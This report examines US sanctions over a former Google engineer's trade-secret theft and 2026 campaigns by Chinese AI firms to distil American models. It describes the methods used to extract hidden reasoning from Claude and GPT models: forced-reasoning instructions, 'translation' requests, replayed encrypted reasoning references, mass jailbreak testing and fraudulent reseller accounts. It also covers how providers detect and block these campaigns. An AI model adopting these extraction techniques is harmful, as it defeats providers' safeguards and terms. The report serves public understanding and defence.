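On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law from January 2023. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of American trade secrets since 5 January 2023 (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese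 Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

The acquittal was no obstacle for the State Department, because the test it applied to Zhisuan does not mention a foreign government. The department also did not have to convince a jury. It is not obvious how Zhisuan benefitted, since Ding founded it six months after he stopped copying the documents and prosecutors never showed that he used them. The department pointed to his claims that the company could replicate Google's infrastructure.

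MiraclePlus is accused of giving Zhisuan seed capital in return for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing, but The Wire China describes an agreement dated 20 November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus a 7 percent stake. Both accounts could be true if MiraclePlus signed but never paid. The Chinese commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said China's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

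### Is the test too strict, or was the claim too strong?

The acquittal can be read as a sign that the law does not fit China. Ding's possible partners and customers included state-owned companies, a ministry's institute and local governments, and Beijing had made AI a national priority. Anyone who planned to build AI supercomputers there could expect the state to be among the buyers. On this view, a thief who starts a private company there serves the government's aims whether or not he has spoken to an official, so a law that depends on his state of mind when he copied a file will fail to cover most of the harm.

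This argument has some force, but almost any useful technology taken to China could benefit the state in this sense, so there would be almost no difference between the two offences whenever the thief planned to work there. A looser definition of benefit might not have saved this case, because the evidence of Ding's interest in the state dates from after the theft. If he had copied new files in November 2023, while he was meeting state-owned companies, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case under the existing law.

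The other reading is that officials claimed a state link they could not prove. When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official spoke of theft "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China", and the Justice Department said he had intended to benefit two entities controlled by its government. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, went further and said he had stolen the technology on behalf of the Chinese government, which would mean he was working for it. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025, long before the trial, that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

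The public record supports the second reading better, at least for the period when Ding was copying. The evidence of the theft is unusually good, because it includes server logs, the files themselves and testimony from both sides. The evidence of state involvement consists of an application, some meetings and a list of customers he hoped to win. Ding approached the state in each case, and nothing shows that an official asked him to take anything. But the jury found the evidence sufficient, and an appeals court may agree.

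### Other insiders

Most insider disputes between AI companies do not involve a state. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot before starting a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this. Both suits are civil claims about competition between two American companies. In a similar but older criminal case, Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars from Google and later became an Uber executive, received 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

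The insider cases with clearer links to foreign states come from the defence industry. The US Department of Justice describes an engineer, Gong, who applied to Chinese talent programmes with plans for components that he said could improve radar and missile navigation. He received 46 months for trade-secret theft, nearly four times Ding's sentence. Prosecutors can therefore win a substantial prison term without an espionage conviction.

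Peter Williams, an executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, also pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets, as Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports. His case led to the first sanctions under the law that the State Department later used against Zhisuan. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the sanctions' main target as Operation Zero, a Russian company accused of brokering the stolen secrets. Such a broker makes a state's role harder to prove, because the insider may never deal with a government or learn who the final customer is.

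## Campaigns to copy American models through their public interfaces

A company can copy some of a rival model's abilities by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. This doesn't require an insider, whereas Ding had to work at Google to copy its documents. During 2026, American developers accused a growing list of Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations. There is fairly strong evidence that companies collected the answers, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese government's role.

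### How distillation works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the textbook form of distillation, the student sees the teacher's full list of probabilities, and training makes the student's own list more similar to it. At each position in a text, the training program calculates the student's error:

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "The weather today is", the teacher gives "sunny" 0.7, "rainy" 0.2 and "cold" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.887. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to 0.802, its lowest possible value. As in pre-training, the program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

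Customers of a closed model can rarely see these probabilities, which would also be awkward to use because two companies' models usually divide text into different tokens. A rival therefore collects the teacher's text and fine-tunes the student to predict it, as a developer would with answers written by people. If the teacher wrote "sunny", the loss at that position is −log q("sunny"), or 0.693 for this student.

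One answer reveals much less than the full list of probabilities. But the teacher's words are sampled according to those probabilities, so over many answers "sunny" will appear about 70 percent of the time, and the student's average loss will approach the same 0.887. A rival who can't see the probabilities can partly make up for that by sending more requests.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of Chinese documents published in Khaleej Times, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-72B.

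Companies also use a stronger model for other parts of training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI outside China, had Claude write and solve training tasks and filter data. American officials and companies tend to call all of this distillation.

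### Why reasoning and tool use are the main targets

Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes tried to collect chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. A student model learns almost nothing about how to solve a hard mathematics problem from the answer alone, which may be a single number, but a chain of thought 2,000 tokens long gives it 2,000 small steps to imitate. The teacher model's developer usually spent a great deal of money training this skill, by having the model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts.

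Records of tool use are valuable for a similar reason. When a model carries out a long task by itself as an agent, it opens files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries something else. The web is full of finished software but has few complete records of the steps people took to write it.

Developers therefore try to keep the full reasoning hidden, and Claude normally shows users only a summary. Anthropic describes several ways companies got around this. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected most of them, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

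Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek exploited a feature of the API to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. With each answer, Claude returns a coded reference to that reasoning so that it can resume it when the conversation continues. The two companies saved these references, opened new sessions with them, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

A simpler method than extracting a model's hidden reasoning is to show the model a finished answer and ask it to imagine the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek did this with Claude in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. A student model can learn from the imagined reasoning even if no model reached the answer that way.

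### The accusations

Suspicion of DeepSeek began well before the formal accusations. Fortune (2025) reports that rumours of distillation had circulated since the company released V3 in December 2024 and grew after it released R1 in January 2025. Around that time, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI investigated DeepSeek, among others, but declined to give Fortune details of its evidence.

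Three developers made detailed complaints in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed methods to get around its access restrictions and systematically harvest outputs, Just Security reports. OpenAI also said most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

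Anthropic made a much larger complaint, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. The White House memorandum on distillation followed in April. That month, Toner (2026), who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

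In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic said Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. In a September report covering seven companies, Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured.

| Company | Exchanges in February report | Exchanges in September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
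| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | | |
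| SenseTime | not named | no figure | | |

DeepSeek averaged more than half as many requests per day as Alibaba during the periods Anthropic counted. DeepSeek's total is much smaller partly because Anthropic counted its traffic for only two weeks.

Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. It says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges per day, so at most 93 million of the 151 million could have taken place in July. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, about twice the number given in the letter for April to June. The letter's count may have stopped early in June, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba afterwards.

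The number of exchanges is a good measure of how heavily these companies relied on Claude, but it also probably overstates how much text went into training. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot used hundreds of thousands of its exchanges to answer its own customers, and Anthropic does not say how many of these Moonshot saved for training. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model design.

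### How the companies got access

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its terms and OpenAI's also restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. The accused companies therefore needed to get access without using their own names.

The companies behind these campaigns got much of their access to American models from resellers known as transfer stations. A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses stolen API keys. A customer in China sends a request to the reseller, whose software passes it on through one of the accounts and returns the answer. The model's provider sees only the reseller's account. Moonshot's requests, for example, came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Resellers could also use the keys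 stolen from AI platforms in October 2026.

Banning accounts one at a time does little against such a network. Anthropic found one that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

American models are also sold through cloud providers and through aggregators, companies that offer many developers' models through one interface. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some aggregators automatically obscure customer information, and that the Chinese companies' software switched to another route whenever a provider blocked one. These companies also saved money by sharing premium subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly fee, among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's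 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun spread its requests evenly across a pool of employees' accounts.

A company can also train on answers that other people requested. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts. SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect exchanges.

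Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if the companies' own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The forwarded requests gave the companies realistic examples from working programmers, which are difficult to invent. Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its own models and replayed them to Claude, but did not show the customers Claude's answers.

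### Linking the accounts to companies

Since resellers hide their customers, Anthropic had to infer who was behind the accounts. In February, it said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

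Links to named employees are much better evidence than an address in China. But Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. Anthropic also has an interest in how the public sees the campaigns, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, which it argues the campaigns undermine. Assigning each request to the right company is also difficult, because some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too.

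Anthropic also says what the companies did with Claude's answers. For example, it says Alibaba used them in training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider could not normally see this in its logs, but some of the companies had Claude build their training systems. SenseTime had it write the distillation software and launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could probably learn about the training from the requests.

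Chinese researchers' own papers confirm the practice on a smaller scale. Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in languages other than Chinese. They improved and graded these examples, then trained small versions of Qwen on them. In February 2026, researchers at Meituan, a food-delivery company, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a similar method, in which they trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents. The papers show that training on American models' answers was ordinary enough for Chinese researchers to write about it openly, though neither describes fake accounts or millions of requests.

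### The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory

In an advisory published on 8 September 2026, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted to copy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives the example of Z.AI, which the agencies say had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop chain-of-thought reasoning.

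Some of the dates in the lists cannot be right. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek drew on 12 American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3.

DeepSeek later published updated versions under similar names. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, tested one of these, R1-0528, released in May 2025. The table below pairs each of the eight models with the first DeepSeek version released at least four weeks after it, which allows a little time to collect answers and train on them.

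| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
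| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The later versions explain part of the problem, since DeepSeek could have used all eight models for V3 if "V3" includes everything up to V3.2. But it could not have used Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 for R1, because all four appeared after R1-0528, the last version of R1. The agencies also seem to have meant the original R1, since they describe it as released in early 2025. Nobody could have collected answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 for any DeepSeek model.

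The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. An update to M2 in December could explain this. In Moonshot's entry, the agencies list Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image as two models, although the first is a nickname for the second. They also include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt, so Moonshot would not have needed a fake account to use it.

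These mistakes suggest that the agencies merged lists from several sources without checking them closely. They are a reason not to rely on any single entry without other evidence, but they do not refute the main accusation, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before DeepSeek released V3.

One of the agencies' most striking claims is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios had already made a similar accusation in June, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic's September report does not corroborate the claim. It says that only one of the company's distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.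 The two public accounts are hard to reconcile, though the agencies may have information that Anthropic chose not to publish.

The agencies publish little that would let an outsider check their claims. Some of the most vivid details that SecureWorld reports from the advisory, such as MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for imagined reasoning, had already appeared in Anthropic's February disclosure. If the agencies took these details from there, the advisory does not independently confirm them. The agencies must have had other sources too, because they accuse StepFun, which Anthropic does not name in either of its reports.

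### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's commerce ministry answered the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a "neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use. The ministry said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also objected that American security agencies were interfering in ordinary commerce to protect private companies. The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had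 provided no evidence.

The complaint about evidence and the point that distillation is common both have some merit. Engadget notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But many Chinese models are open for anyone to download, so an American company can usually distil one without a false identity. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the fake accounts or the forwarding of customers' requests.

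None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). Companies often stay silent about legal risks, so their silence is not an admission.

### Awareness, encouragement and direction

American statements do not always distinguish between what Beijing knew, what it encouraged and what it ordered. The White House memorandum of April 2026, as quoted by Lawfare, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors" in its opening, though a company based in China does not necessarily have the government's backing.

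The NSA, CISA and FBI claim only that Beijing is likely aware of the campaigns. They present no direct evidence, but other reporting makes the claim plausible, at least for 2026. Three people told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Another source said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of outputs begins. A regulator asked that question must know that companies are at least considering the practice. None of this shows what Beijing knew in late 2024, when the agencies say DeepSeek's campaign was already under way.

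The best public evidence on whether the Chinese government encourages distillation is a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that the government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. In January, eight Chinese government agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have also encouraged techniques that need less computing power.

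A manufacturer could follow this policy without breaking any provider's terms, for example by distilling a large Qwen model into a small one that runs on factory equipment. But the policy also creates demand for cheap, capable models, which a company that copies Claude can help meet. CyberScoop reports that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. This is a stronger claim than the agencies' "likely with Chinese government awareness", and Reuters' findings support it only for distillation in general.

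According to a US official, when the Americans raised the matter in Chengdu, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where a company's conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A government that knows of a practice and does not stop it is tolerating it, which can matter a great deal to the victims but is different from running the campaign.

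Nobody has published evidence that Beijing directed any of these campaigns, and the three agencies do not claim that it did. The documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to carry them out, but this proves little, since a secret order would not appear there. The companies had strong commercial reasons to act without an order.

Some of what Anthropic found makes close state control less likely. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a single person to what he believed was Kimi. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude, and so to an American company. DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police, and with requests that exposed working credentials for a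 Russian government database. If Chinese security services had been supervising these operations, they would have had good reason to stop such requests from reaching an American company.

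## What copying a model's outputs is worth and how it is countered

The harm from these campaigns depends on how much a student model gains from training on a stronger model's answers. Small experiments have produced large gains in particular skills, such as mathematics. No outsider has measured the gain for a leading Chinese model, so claims about how much copying Claude or GPT helped those models rest on indirect evidence.

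### Gains in controlled experiments

A small set of good examples can teach a model to reason through harder problems. For *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. They then trained an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Before this training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15. Training on all 59,000 examples the team had gathered raised the score only to 16.

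In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scores on its own attempts. It trained two copies of the same 32-billion-weight Alibaba model, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other by distillation, using about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own, much larger models.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Trained on DeepSeek's examples | R1 itself |
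|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test and avoided most of the costly trial and error, but it still scored below R1. It also depended on Alibaba's earlier pre-training of the student and DeepSeek's training of the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

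OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, describes a test of how much a student model gains from a stronger model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on the stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw the answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use that customers see.

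The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing OpenAI tested. With less, the other copy did better. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit how much dangerous skill a copier gains. The result also suggests that a company with enough chips for reinforcement learning can make up much of the difference. Both copies learned from the stronger model, so the study does not measure how much distillation helps overall.

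### What Chinese models owe to American ones

The American agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the accused companies' work is hard to test. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

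CNAS instead infers the value of distillation from the companies' behaviour. They compete in a cutthroat market and are unlikely to put so much effort into something useless. A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread, and a Fudan University researcher urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. China also has a less developed industry for expert-written training data, so developers may use American models' answers instead. Distillation therefore probably helps, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the most important factor. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, citing the Reuters investigation, reports that people in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs.

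The amount of text copied is weaker evidence than it seems. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion. CNAS writes that even a third of Lambert's total would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but a third is only 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek also made only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. At Lambert's rate, those contained 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than Epoch's estimate for R1.

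Comparing finished models does not settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since programming and science skills may be easier to copy, but CNAS points out that it could be explained equally well by companies putting their limited resources into skills customers pay for.

Researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions looked for more specific traces of copying in August 2026. They gave open models 90 questions, along with the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. For some questions, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced continuations strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote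 that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and Moonshot had denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation.

The most direct recent claim comes from the technology news site The Information. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, the site cited people with direct knowledge who said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for models they released in October. OpenAI began releasing Astra only in early September, about six weeks before DeepSeek's model came out, so if the claim is right, the companies probably used Astra's answers in the final stages of training rather than to build a model from the start.

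Copying does not remove the need for chips. A company that uses American models to write its training data frees its own chips for other work, but it still needs chips to pre-train its model, train it on the collected data, and serve customers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked Moonshot to large distillation campaigns, so it would have less to fear from losing that access if distillation could replace computing power.

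### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a copy learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals, and someone who wants programming skill collects working programs rather than refusals. OpenAI adds that a copy may learn skills useful for attacks from harmless answers about coding and defence, in which case the copier could obtain those skills without asking anything the original would refuse.

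But these arguments rest mostly on how training works, not on measurements of copied models. A student model's developer can also add its own safety training, so weak safeguards may reflect that developer's choices more than the copying.

Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, which it claims Zhipu built with cyber capabilities extracted from American models, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far, but that rating does not measure how much of its skill came from copying. Because the model is open, anyone who downloads it could train away its refusals, whether or not Zhipu copied other models to build it.

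### Breach of contract, fraud or theft

Distillation is not illegal in itself. AI developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in August as an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

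The accused companies' clearest offence is breaching the providers' terms, but if the customer who agreed to those terms was fictitious, a provider can do little beyond closing the account.

Using fake accounts may also be a crime. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials could count as wire fraud or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. Just Security thinks this law applies more directly than trade-secret law, but notes that the United States could hardly enforce an indictment against people in China. Resellers are also hard to reach. When Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, it named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

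Courts have not settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Answers that any customer can buy are unlikely to qualify. Hidden reasoning is more likely to, because its owner encrypts it and tries to stop customers from reading it. A charge of economic espionage would also require proof of a link to a foreign government, which prosecutors failed to provide in Ding's case.

Copyright is probably the weakest legal ground. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for American copyright, and a model's answer has none. Providers' terms also generally give customers ownership of the answers they receive.

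Critics add that the accusers trained on other people's work without permission. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* notes that a court ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted material was fair use, but that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had pirated authors' works. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

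Just Security answers that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has a security interest regardless of what the companies did. The first point is a good reply if the complaint is about deception, but it is much weaker if the complaint is about learning from someone else's text, because a distiller could borrow Anthropic's own fair-use argument. The security interest may justify a government response, but it does not make copying theft. Under present law, the case against the Chinese companies is stronger on how they got access than on what they did with the models' outputs.

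### Finding copiers among the customers

A provider can examine what a customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. Resellers can disguise everything except the content of the requests, which must reach the model in readable form. Providers therefore look for requests that try to get the model to reveal its reasoning, and for similar requests spread across many accounts.

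Copying is harder to counter when a model is sold through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it does not share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers, so Anthropic may see little of a campaign that reaches Claude that way. The same promise protects honest businesses that send confidential documents to Claude.

Stricter identity checks also affect honest users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational, research and start-up accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Students and new companies often have fewer documents to prove their identity than established businesses do.

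A subtler defence is to alter the answers so that they remain useful to readers but are less useful for training a student model. Anthropic was developing such measures in June, according to Just Security. A provider that gives altered answers only to suspected copiers need not reveal that it suspects them. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying might get worse answers without knowing why.

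Because copiers spread their requests over several providers, each company sees only part of a campaign. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI shared its findings about a July campaign with the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

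American law slows this cooperation. Companies worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust rules, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what they may disclose about customers. CNAS proposes that companies share digital fingerprints of suspicious requests, so that matches reveal a campaign without revealing the text. A simple version would be easy to evade, because changing one word changes the fingerprint.

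### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Developers put most of their effort into protecting chains of thought, but hiding them only partly works. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) introduces models that reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better in mathematics, science and programming than those trained on answers and summaries alone. The copier needs extra computing power to make the reconstructions but does not have to break the provider's protection.

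The protection has also had gaps. In August, the team from Tübingen got weaker models from the same provider to reveal the encrypted reasoning that passes back and forth during a conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their systems after the researchers warned them.

OpenAI's changes did not close a related route. In August, the security company Xint found that OpenAI's feature for compressing long conversations could expose raw reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. Xint argued that copiers could have used it on a large scale, but did not report training a model on what it recovered.

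OpenAI says its newest models are much better protected against attempts to extract their reasoning. In its own tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

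In July, OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. If real attackers succeeded as often as the automated attackers in OpenAI's test, those requests would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of reasoning under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. But OpenAI designed both the defence and the test, and real attackers can spend months looking for a method the test did not include.

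### Anthropic's October measures

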